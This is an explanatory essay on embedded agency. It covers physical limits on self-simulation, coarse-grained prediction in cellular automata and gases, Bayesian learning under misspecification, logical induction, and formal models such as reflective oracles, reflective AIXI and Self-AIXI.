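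Physicists still argue about Landauer's principle. *Disentangling Brillouin's negentropy law of information* (2025), which examines Brillouin's proposed link between information and entropy, describes Landauer's idea as reductionist and containing inconsistencies. Researchers have tested the limit with tiny cantilevers and magnets, but disagree about what the results mean. The dispute makes little difference for present-day hardware. A 30-watt laptop gives off as much heat in a second as Landauer's minimum for erasing 10^22 bits.

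Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat released by erasing information, but a computer can avoid erasing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that it can keep a record of its steps, copy out the answer, and then run the steps backwards until the record is gone. In principle, such a machine could produce as little heat as we like. It would need extra time and memory, and its moving charges would still have gravity and electric fields.

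### What a shield can block

Metal can block much of a computer's electromagnetic leakage, but without a shield this leakage is much more disruptive than gravity. If an electron moves 100 nanometres directly towards or away from an electrically charged air molecule one metre away, the change in the electron's field displaces the molecule by about 8 × 10^−30 metres in one free flight. In the classical calculation, the prediction fails after eight collisions, or one nanosecond.

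A millimetre of copper weakens a one-megahertz radio wave by a factor of about four million, but this delays the failure by fewer than three collisions. Each further millimetre delays it by the same amount, so a metre of copper would gain about a third of a microsecond. Copper works better at higher frequencies, but it doesn't stop steady magnetic fields. Real boxes also leak at their seams and where cables pass through.

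Heat is harder to contain. If no heat could leave the box, the computer would keep getting hotter until it stopped working. A designer could put a block of ice inside, but it would eventually melt.

Nothing can block gravity. Metal can shield an electric charge because it contains both positive and negative charges, which move until their fields cancel the field from outside. Nobody has found negative mass that could do the same for gravity. A designer could reduce the change in gravity by moving a matching weight in the opposite direction. This partly happens anyway, because a floating computer that moves a gram to the left also moves the rest of itself slightly to the right, but the two effects don't cancel everywhere because the masses are in different places. An arrangement that cancelled all but a millionth of the change would delay the failure by between two and three collisions.

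Distance fully protects the gas from the computer's calculation for a limited time, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the computer is one light-second from the gas. Data about the gas at noon reaches the computer one second after noon. If it starts calculating then, the calculation can't affect the gas until two seconds after noon. A fast enough computer could use the second in between to predict what the gas will do before the calculation disturbs it. It would also need data about everything else that could reach the gas by then, including the effects of its own earlier activity. To predict further ahead, it would have to include the effects of the calculation as well.

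### Why error correction protects only one side

A computer's atoms are always moving, yet it gives the same answer each time it runs the same program. This is possible because its logical state (the values of its bits) depends on very little of its microstate (the exact physical state of its matter).

A memory cell might store a 1 as a charge of about 60,000 electrons and a 0 as almost no charge. The circuit that reads it only checks whether the charge is above or below halfway. If a hundred electrons leak away, the circuit still reads a 1, and it restores the missing charge when it refreshes the cell. An error-correcting code also stores extra bits so that the computer can find and repair a bit that has flipped. Albrecht and Phillips use a computer like this as an example of a machine that engineers can design so well that the quantum fluctuations of its particles don't affect the steps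 of the calculation.

Wolpert's shielding condition requires that the environment not influence the computer's later states. Ordinary engineering nearly meets this condition for logical states, except in rare events such as a cosmic ray flipping too many bits at once to correct.

Popper's one-way membrane had to protect the system from its predictor. Error correction instead protects the computer's bits from disturbances in the room, so the computer can still disturb the room. The hundred missing electrons don't change how the circuit reads the bit, but their field still reaches the air. Correcting the error can even add to the disturbance, because replacing a faulty bit with the right one erases the difference between them, and the energy from this usually leaves as heat.

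To simulate the room exactly, the simulator needs to know the microstate of its own hardware as well as its program and input. Two laptops can run the same program on the same data, and hold the same bits at every step, while their electrons and atoms move differently. In a classical universe, the air around them would soon differ too.

This affects how we apply Wolpert's proof, which relies on a deterministic law g. If the computer's state includes only its bits, and the environment's state includes every molecule of air, the same starting pair can lead to several later states, so there is no such law. We can restore it by adding the microscopic details of the hardware to the environment's state, or by describing the air more coarsely, so that those details no longer matter.

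### How much more data the simulator needs

The first solution requires a huge amount of data. Based on the measured entropy of silicon, specifying the microstate of one kilogram at room temperature takes about 7 × 10^25 bits. If a kilogram of storage hardware held a petabyte, it would store 8 × 10^15 bits, about ten billion times too few. Adding more storage doesn't help, because every extra kilogram adds about ten billion times more microscopic detail than it can record.

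Cooling the hardware reduces the gap, because a perfect crystal close to absolute zero has very few possible microstates to record. But error correction works by letting many microstates represent the same logical state. If each logical state had only one microstate, any disturbance would change the computer's bits. So a computer with reliable bits can't use them to hold a complete record of whatever microstate it is in, because the same bits correspond to many microstates.

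Wolpert's computer could add memory and then record an earlier microstate. But in his model the environment has a fixed, finite number of states, and each new piece of memory has its own microscopic details. The new memory would have to arrive in a known state, or in one the program could calculate.

The classical gas also requires extremely precise data. Each collision magnifies errors about 300 times, so following a molecule through one more collision requires about two and a half more decimal digits of its starting position. A molecule has about eight billion collisions per second, so following it for one second requires about 20 billion digits. An agent that knew the universe's rule and simple starting state would not have to measure these digits. It could calculate the microstate of its own chips in the same way as everything else, but this would take far more work than if it needed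 only the chips' bits.

### Why the loop isn't a contradiction

A simulator that includes its own effects doesn't need the answer before it starts. Its push on the air depends on the calculation, and the result of the calculation depends on that push, but these events happen one after another. An electron's position now affects the air a little later, and the air may affect the computer after that. A program that works forward one step at a time never needs a later state to calculate an earlier one.

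Suppose the fourth cell of the toy universe is part of a computer, and the calculation could leave it on or off at step 0. We can run the rule for both cases and compare the results. At step 1 they differ in the third and fifth cells, and at step 2 in the second and sixth. At step 3 they differ in four cells, and at step 4 they don't differ at all. The same cells differ whatever the other seven cells contain at the start. The rule updates the cells the computer disturbs in the same way as the rest of the row.

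The program doesn't need a separate theory of its own effects. If it applies the law to every particle, including those in its chips, it already accounts for the forces between them. Kleene's theorem lets the program obtain its own text, and the rest of the hardware's state is part of the data. The answer still comes late if the computer keeps it, but the delay lemma implies this even for hardware that has no weight and gives off no heat.

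The loop can cause a problem if the computer has to store its prediction before the event. Suppose the air could be in any of N microstates at noon, and the computer must write down which one by eleven o'clock. Each possible prediction puts the electrons in its memory in different places, so in a classical universe each could lead to a different state of the air. The prediction is correct only if it is a fixed point, meaning that storing it leads to the state it describes.

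The red and green box is wired to have no fixed point, but the air isn't wired to either oppose or agree with the prediction. If the results are effectively random, each prediction has a 1 in N chance of being correct. The chance that all N are wrong is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% when N is large. A correct prediction would exist about 63% of the time, but the computer might have to check an enormous number of candidates to find it. Checking each candidate would also move electrons, so the program would have to include the effects of the search. A computer that writes down its answer after noon doesn't need a fixed point, because by then the answer can't change what the air did.

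## What can an agent predict with a model smaller than the world?

A computer can predict the air pressure in a sealed room for hours, even if its predictions of individual molecules fail within nanoseconds. Pressure depends on the size of the room, the number of molecules and their average energy. Collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, so the pressure stays almost the same whichever molecules collide.

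In physics, coarse-graining means describing a system by a few summary quantities and ignoring its microscopic detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office with about 10^25 molecules, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. In an average over that many molecules, the random differences almost cancel, typically changing the result by about one part in three trillion.

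Climate can be predicted further ahead than weather. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until, after about two weeks, the forecast is of little use for a particular day. But we can be confident that New York will be warmer next July than next January, because that depends mainly on how much sunlight the city receives. Some events left out of a climate forecast can still make it wrong. For example, a large volcanic eruption could lower the average temperature for a year or two.

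### When a summary has its own law

A summary is predictable if its next value depends on its present value and hardly at all on the detail left out. Many summaries fail this test. In the toy universe, one example is the number of cells that are on. The rows at steps 1 and 2 both have two cells on, but the first leads to a row with two on and the second to a row with four, so no law for the number alone could give both results.

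A better summary divides the row into pairs and records whether the two cells in each pair differ:

| Step | Row in pairs | Do the cells differ? (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 01 00 00 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 01 00 01 00 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 00 00 00 00 | 0 0 0 0 |

The four digits on the right also follow the toy rule, with one update for every two steps of the full row. Each summary fits 16 rows, but we can predict the next summary without knowing which row is the real one.

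In symbols, let f be the original rule, S the summary, and g the law for the summary. If T is the number of original steps in one step of the summary, then for every starting row a,

S(f^T(a)) = g(S(a))

Running the full system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and running the smaller system.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's cellular automata

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for summaries like this in the 256 simplest cellular automata. These have a single row of cells, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The toy universe follows rule 90 on the standard list.

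They grouped the cells into blocks and tried different ways of replacing each block with a single symbol. For each way, they ran the original rule from every combination of three neighbouring blocks. They accepted it only if combinations with the same symbols always led to the same new symbol, because the symbols then followed a rule of their own.

They found a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. They didn't know whether the other 16 had none or the search needed more computing power. Some of the 240 summaries don't make prediction easier, because the law for a summary can be as complicated as the original rule.

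Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but it has a much simpler summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and recorded only whether all three were on. This summary follows rule 128, under which a solid block loses one cell from each end at every step. For example, if a row contains only a solid block of 30 cells that lines up with the groups, the summary starts with a block of ten cells. That block disappears after five steps of rule 128, which correspond to 15 steps of rule 146.

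The detail that this summary ignores still affects the full system. In Israeli and Goldenfeld, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a small change to the starting row of rule 146 spreads without limit, yet the summary stays exactly the same. Similarly, a small push to a gas can change every later collision without changing the pressure.

The same paper includes a model of one-lane traffic, in which each car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Recording only the number of cars in each pair of spaces is enough to predict how traffic jams develop.

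The result for rule 110 is the most relevant to computational irreducibility, the claim that some processes have no shortcut for predicting them. Rule 110 can run any program, so no general method can predict everything about its long-term behaviour. But it never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. A summary that records only where this pattern occurs is therefore blank from the first step onwards. *Prediction* describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained. That seems too generous, since the summary shows only that one pattern never returns. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the resulting dynamics trivial.

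They also showed how to build a less trivial example. If every cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, we can ignore the letters and easily predict the digits. So there can be shortcuts to some facts about a system even when there is none to its complete state, though these may not be the facts an agent needs.

### A box of argon after 20 seconds

In *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kwa (2024) asked about a case between these extremes. A perfect one-metre cube contains one mole of argon (about 6 × 10^23 atoms) at room temperature. A forecaster knows the position and velocity of every atom, except that one atom is displaced by an angstrom (0.1 nanometres) in an unknown direction. Can the forecaster say with more than 51% confidence which half of the box will hold more atoms after 20 seconds?

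The pressure is easy to predict, at about 2,400 pascals. We can also be sure that the two halves will hold almost equal numbers of atoms. The difference is typically about 800 billion atoms, or roughly one part in a trillion, and the forecaster has to say which half has more.

Kwa thought this was impossible. Colliding balls are a standard example of chaos, and each atom collides millions of times in 20 seconds. Another user, habryka, expected the forecaster to be right more than 99.999% of the time, because so many atoms should have some structure that remains predictable.

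The replies to *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* include several estimates:

- One commenter used a published growth rate for errors in a simulated gas. At that rate, an error of one angstrom would grow to the size of the box in about a tenth of a second.
- Another calculated that a single atom would drift only about 20 centimetres in 20 seconds, because collisions keep turning it back. An atom that starts near the left wall will probably still be in the left half, but small uncertainties about many atoms could still make the majority unpredictable.
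- Others thought that sound waves might preserve the information. Even a gas at rest contains extremely faint waves, and moving one atom would hardly affect them. The commenters didn't know whether these waves would last long enough.

Two kinds of pattern can keep one half of the gas denser than the other, and we can estimate how long they last from the standard formulas for sound and heat in a gas. One is the lowest-frequency sound wave, in which gas moves from end to end and back about 160 times a second. The other is a difference in temperature, since warmer gas is less dense at the same pressure. If the walls are perfectly smooth and absorb no heat, each loses only about 12 to 16% of its strength in 20 seconds.

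Finer patterns fade faster, and random collisions keep creating new ones. If we account for both effects, a forecaster who followed the original patterns would pick the correct side about 79% of the time. By this estimate, the answer to Kwa's question is yes, but habryka's figure is much too high. Real walls would rub against the gas and exchange heat with it, so the patterns would fade sooner.

After an hour, even in the perfect box, the forecaster would do no better than a coin toss, but the pressure would be as predictable as before. More intelligence wouldn't help, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues more generally that chaos prevents some reliable predictions no matter how intelligent the predictor is.

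### When every hypothesis is false

An agent that uses only coarse models may have no hypothesis that is exactly true. This would violate realizability, the assumption in much of Bayesian learning theory that one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

Suppose a Bayesian agent believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time and considers the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair. Each head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the 60% hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by 1.5. Each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore rise or fall by ln 1.5, or about 0.405, with each flip.

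Because the coin is fair, these steps form a random walk, which is typically about √n steps from its start after n flips. After 10,000 flips, that is 100 steps, so the log-odds are around 40 in one direction or the other. For example, 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails would give odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favour of the 60% hypothesis.

The agent is now almost certain of something false, even though the 60% hypothesis predicted about 6,000 heads. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and 5,050 heads is even less likely under the 40% hypothesis. If the flips continue, tails will eventually outnumber heads and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis. It will keep changing its mind forever, although the gaps between changes tend to grow.

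This overconfidence can cost money. An agent that is sure of the 60% hypothesis would buy a ticket for 59 cents that pays a dollar if the next flip is heads. The ticket is worth 50 cents, so the agent loses nine cents per flip on average.

Part of the usual guarantee still holds. The agent gives any series of flips at least half the probability that its better hypothesis gives, so it never predicts much worse than that hypothesis. But this is true even if the better hypothesis predicts badly.

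Adding the fair coin to the list would solve the problem. Even if the agent initially gave it a probability of one in a billion, the fair coin would usually become the most probable hypothesis within about 2,000 flips. An agent inside a large world can't always add the true hypothesis so easily, because a complete hypothesis would have to describe the agent too. Some formal models restore realizability, the condition that the true hypothesis is on the list, by giving agents access to reflective oracles.

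The agent also benefits from checking whether any hypothesis fits well in absolute terms. The count of 5,050 heads is 19 standard deviations below what the 60% hypothesis predicts, so a simple statistical test would reject that hypothesis. The agent would then know to look for another hypothesis, but not which one to add.

### Not knowing what a model implies

An agent with the universe's rule and starting row in its notebook has a true hypothesis but is still logically uncertain about what that hypothesis implies. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) compare two reasons for not knowing what a computer will output when we know its program. We may not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know everything about the computer but not have done the calculation, for example if it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even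 or odd.

We can resolve the first kind of uncertainty only by looking at the coin, and the second just by thinking. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the second kind, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day, the reasoner sets new prices while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences. Traders are programs that see the prices and decide what to buy and sell.

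A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A logical inductor is a computable reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

A trader can correct a mistake without a complete theory of the world. If a sentence and its negation together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both and make a profit without understanding either. If a price keeps rising and falling, another trader can buy low and sell high. The reasoner can avoid losing money to these traders only by making its prices consistent and letting them settle.

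The same approach deals with the problem of the two coins. Suppose the agent with only the 40% and 60% hypotheses set prices for whether successive digits of π are even. As far as anyone can tell, the results behave like fair coin flips. A trader could sell when the price was close to 60 cents and buy when it was close to 40, gaining about ten cents per digit on average. If no efficient trader can predict the results better than chance, a logical inductor's prices will approach 50 cents.

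To set prices, the algorithm first combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, limiting each one's budget and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices that leave the combined trader with almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change. The pollster's self-consistent forecast depended on a similar condition.

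### What logical induction guarantees and what it costs

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes several guarantees. One is that if an efficient program can write out a list of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the theorem prover won't prove that sentence until much later.

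For example, the nth sentence might say that row 2^n of rule 110 doesn't contain the pattern 01010. Checking the hundredth sentence by running the rule would take more than 10^30 steps, but a logical inductor would eventually learn to assign a high probability to each new sentence by the day it came up.

No reasoner can identify all the programs that never finish. But if a program can efficiently list some of them, a logical inductor also learns not to expect the listed programs to finish within any time limit that a program can calculate.

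Logical inductors can even handle sentences about their own prices. Consider a sentence that says its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its share is worth $1. Otherwise, it is false and its share is worth nothing. This is much like the red and green box. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents. The prices are stable, but we can't tell from them whether a particular sentence is true.

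These guarantees apply in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm has an "abysmal runtime", and a single "day" can take an enormous amount of computing. They also proved that no program can calculate how long we must wait for the price of each provable sentence to get close to $1. If one could, we could find out whether any given sentence is provable by waiting that long and checking its price, but no program can decide provability in general.

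The algorithm also can't direct its computation to the question an agent needs to answer. Its guarantee may be useless to an agent that has to act by noon, because the guarantee has no deadline. It is unclear whether a logical inductor has sensible beliefs about what would follow from something it knows to be false, which is what the agent choosing between five and ten dollars needed.

A commenter on MIRI's chapter about world-models argued that theories like logical induction can't guide real agents. It combines all efficient traders, but the combination is too slow to be one of them, just as AIXItl is too slow to be on its own list. The commenter compared this to saying that a good chess player approximates the rule "consult every possible player and weight their moves by past performance", when the player may make similar moves but doesn't consult anyone.

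Another commenter replied that perfect chess requires searching every possible continuation, which is impractical, but that searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. The first commenter answered that many series add up to π. Some are accurate after a few terms and others need thousands, so knowing that they share a limit doesn't help us choose which one to use.

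## Which formal models place the agent inside its environment?

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own prices, but its definition doesn't describe a world in which it runs. Other researchers have started with the world and treated the agent as part of it.

### Space-time embedded intelligence

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring proposed what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. They changed the usual Cartesian setup in two steps. First, they moved the agent's program and memory into the environment, which could then read and rewrite them. An infinitely powerful computer outside the environment still ran the program and returned its results immediately. Then they removed the outside computer, so the environment itself runs the program at whatever speed its laws allow.

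The agent is now a string of bits somewhere in the environment. Let π_1 be that string at the start, and let π_t be what the environment has turned it into by step t. The value of a history so far is

V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces π_t next, u is a utility function that scores the history, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. For each possible next step, the formula adds that step's weighted utility to the value of all later steps, then averages over the possibilities.

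There are no actions in this formula. Unlike AIXI's, it has no maximisation at each step, because the environment determines everything that happens after the start, including the agent's calculations. The only maximisation is over the first program:

π* = arg max V(π_1), where π_1 is at most l bits long

Without the length limit l, the best program might be infinitely long. In practice, l is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. The program can grow after the first step if the environment lets it.

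We can find the best agent in the toy universe by hand. Suppose the fourth and fifth cells are the agent, the other six cells start off, and the utility function counts how many cells in the whole row are on at steps 1 to 3. There are four possible starting programs:

| Fourth and fifth cells at the start | On at step 1 | On at step 2 | On at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
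| 0 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The best agent is 1 1, which we chose by comparing the four totals. Its cells don't choose anything, since they follow the same rule as the other six. At step 2, both of the agent's original cells are off, and the pattern they started is elsewhere in the row. Orseau and Ring warn that the boundary between agent and environment may blur in this way as soon as the two interact.

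The paper concludes that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice. The programmers are part of the environment too, so their choice also follows from earlier conditions. The formula therefore specifies the best initial program, but it doesn't describe deliberation from the agent's point of view.

One example is a square of cells in the Game of Life. One pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting pattern for the square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. It may need to detect and avoid gliders, but it doesn't need to contain a description of the utility function, or even of itself.

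This definition handles Soares's two robot games, in which AIXItl lost because other robots could inspect its registers or measure its temperature. If ρ describes the robots' world, a program is scored on everything that follows from running it. The best program for the first game has the code Omega wants to see in its first eight registers, and the best program for the second keeps its temperature low.

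However, no program can do well in every environment. If environments can read an agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

A program also loses value if it runs out of memory, answers too late, makes self-defeating predictions or disturbs its surroundings in harmful ways. All four difficulties of self-simulation therefore affect the score, but the definition gives no method for overcoming them. Calculating the scores exactly requires working out how the environment develops from every possible starting program. We could do that for the row of eight cells because we are outside it, but we know far too little about ρ to do it for our own universe, as Orseau and Ring admit.

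### Reflective oracles

An embedded agent may also need to predict other agents that are trying to predict it. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a choice.

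In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether an ordinary program will ever finish. That doesn't help the players, because a program that uses a halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle can't in general determine whether that program will finish.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The programs may also toss coins. A query consists of a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. If M is certain to finish and return either 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

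- If M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random and with any odds.

An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query, even though M's behaviour may depend on the oracle's answers.

The obvious test is a contrary program. Let M ask the oracle whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than ½, and then return the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − q, and there are three cases:

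1. If q is less than ½, M returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so q would have to be 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If q is greater than ½, M returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so q would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If q is ½, M returns 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

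Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by tossing a fair coin. The equation is the same as for the red and green box, but the oracle can satisfy it because it can give each answer with probability ½.

We still can't use the oracle to predict what M will return on a particular run. Each query gets its own random answer, so if we ask about M and then M asks about itself, the two answers will differ half the time. But we can find the probability that M returns 1 by asking about other values of p. Queries at ¼ and ¾ show that the probability lies between them, and about twenty well-chosen queries narrow the range to one part in a million.

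### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle has to answer every query about every program, and the right answers depend on one another. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a consistent set of answers exists by looking for a fixed point:

1. Imagine an infinite table of numbers between 0 and 1. For each query, it gives the probability that the oracle answers 1. For each program, it gives the probability that the program returns 1.
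2. Update each program's number by looking one step ahead in its calculation. If the next step is a fair coin toss, the new number is the average of the numbers for the two ways the program could continue. If the next step is a query, weight the two continuations by the oracle's probabilities in the table.
3. Update each query's number. If the table says that M returns 1 with a probability above p, the new number for the query (M, p) is 1. If the probability is below p, the new number is 0. If it equals p, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
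4. Look for a table that this update can leave unchanged. Its probabilities define a reflective oracle.

Brouwer's theorem guaranteed the pollster a self-consistent forecast, but it does not apply here because it requires a process without jumps, and the third step jumps between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues instead used an extension of Shizuo Kakutani's theorem, which allows an update to have a range of possible results. The ranges must have no gaps and must join up at their edges.

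For the contrary program, the allowed result is 1 while q is below ½ and 0 while q is above it. At exactly ½, every number between 0 and 1 is allowed. On a graph, these values form a vertical line joining the two halves, and the line where the new q equals the old q must cross it.

The proof shows that a suitable table exists without giving a way to find one. Many tables are suitable, because the rules don't fully determine the oracle's answer when a probability exactly equals p.

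### Choosing with a reflective oracle

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, whose utilities u(0) and u(1) lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 more than half the time, then takes the action that matches the answer. Suppose action 0 is taking the five-dollar bill, with a utility of 0.5, and action 1 is taking the ten-dollar bill, with a utility of 1. E then returns 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2, or 75%, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the ten.

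Demski and Garrabrant's proof-searching agent took the five because it had proved something true but useless about the action it wasn't going to take. The agent with the oracle avoids this mistake because its designers give it a function that returns the consequences of either action. In a simulated world, the function replaces the output of the agent's decision-making component with a 0 or a 1. This treats the action as a free input, as AIXI does. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore assume a solution to the problem raised by the five-and-ten example, which is how an agent could work out such a function from the code of its world.

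When several of these agents share a world, they always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing its own strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. These agents are ordinary programs within the world, whereas players in classical game theory are special objects that have to be listed in the description of a game.

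Many games have more than one equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so both drivers would keep left under one oracle and right under another. In the model, the choice of oracle determines which side the drivers take before they meet, as laws and habits do for real drivers.

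### Reflective AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses leave out worlds that contain a second AIXI. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the ordinary Turing machines in AIXI's definition with machines that have access to a reflective oracle. The new agent is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses can include worlds with other agents as powerful as itself, which restores realizability in worlds where AIXI lacks it.

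Reflective AIXI still has separate channels for actions and percepts, and its actions are free inputs to every hypothesis. It can model a second reflective AIXI, including what would happen if an anvil fell on that agent. But it plans its own later actions as though an anvil could not affect the machine that chooses them.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the same device to solve an old problem in game theory. Players have a "grain of truth" if each assigns positive probability to what the others will actually do. This is hard to arrange because a player's best response to a set of strategies is often outside that set.

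A small set of strategies can contain the best responses to all mixtures of its members. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also a strategy of this kind. If we add "copy whatever the other player did last time", the best response may no longer be in the set. Leike and colleagues used programs that consult a reflective oracle to build a much larger set, which contains every computable strategy and the best responses to mixtures of strategies in the set.

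A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players will learn to act well in an unknown world. A Bayesian agent that wrongly believes an action would be disastrous may never try it, and so never discover the mistake. Leike and colleagues proved a better result for agents that use Thompson sampling, which pick one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, act for a while as if it were true, then pick again. In any computable game, the probability that these agents play within any given distance of a Nash equilibrium approaches 1 over time.

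Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They report that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove the result for ordinary Bayesian players who already know the game, and they supply a proof.

### Could anyone build a reflective oracle?

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. Suppose one could calculate, to within a third, the probability that the oracle answers 1. A new contrary program could then run that calculation instead of consulting the oracle, and return 0 if the result was above ½ and 1 otherwise. This program involves no chance, so the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, but the program would always return the opposite of the prediction.

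A program can still approximate some reflective oracles step by step. Leike and colleagues list all possible queries and build a series of partial tables. The k-th table covers the first k queries and gives each probability as a multiple of 1/2^k. To check it, a program runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects the table if their outputs contradict it. When the search can't extend a table, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many tables and a complete oracle is known to exist, so the search eventually settles on the beginning of a table that never fails. This makes the oracle limit-computable, though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough.

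So a program can't rely on reflective oracles to find out whether other programs will finish. If it could, it could use this ability to calculate the limit-computable oracle in finite time, and the new contrary program would defeat it.

To see how strong an assumption the oracle is, suppose Emmy lives in a cellular automaton whose rule can also consult the oracle. She knows the rule and the starting row. At eleven o'clock she wants to know whether a certain cell will be on at noon. She writes a program that simulates the whole universe, including herself and her query, until noon and returns 1 if the cell is on. Without running the program, she asks the oracle whether it returns 1 more than half the time, and the oracle answers at once.

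If chance plays no part and her query doesn't affect the cell, the answer is correct. If someone has arranged for the cell to do the opposite of what she hears, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, and she can learn from further queries only that the chance is ½.

The other difficulties disappear only because the definition lets the oracle answer in one step, however long the calculation would take. The oracle also needs no memory in Emmy's world, has no weight, and produces no heat. Emmy still couldn't write down the complete state of her universe, because she has room for only a few of the oracle's answers.

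The theory gives an agent consistent beliefs about itself by assuming it has access to a reflective oracle. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, nobody can build one, because a program could calculate the probabilities of any device we built, and no program can calculate a reflective oracle's. Emmy could run the step-by-step search and use its latest guess, but another program could make the same guess and do the opposite.

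Wyeth and colleagues also question the assumption that all the players share one oracle, which they find hard to justify for people. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, since the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. They also speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture.

### Self-AIXI

Where AIXI searches for the best plan, Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, predicts what it will do later. It keeps one model of the environment, written ξ, and another of its own policy, written ζ. Both are mixtures of many hypotheses, and experience changes the weights. At each step the agent compares its available actions by this value:

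value of an action = expected total reward if ξ predicts the percepts and ζ predicts the agent's later actions

It takes the action with the highest value. The only choice it optimises is the next one.

The robot that keeps returning to radioactive rooms shows how AIXI and Self-AIXI differ. Suppose a visit to the room is worth 10 if the robot behaves properly and nothing if radiation makes it misbehave, while staying outside is worth 5. AIXI plans to behave properly, so it calculates a value of 10 for the visit and goes in. If Self-AIXI misbehaved on 60% of its recorded visits, its model of itself will predict about a 60% chance of misbehaving on the next one. It therefore calculates a value of about 4 for the visit and stays outside. This works only if the record contains the robot's actual actions rather than its intended ones.

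Wyeth and colleagues point out that planning by search takes a lot of computation, and that practical systems already train a model on the results of earlier searches to narrow down later ones. Self-AIXI is an extreme version of this approach that relies on the model alone. They also think Self-AIXI resembles human planning, because we make plans without knowing which of them we will follow.

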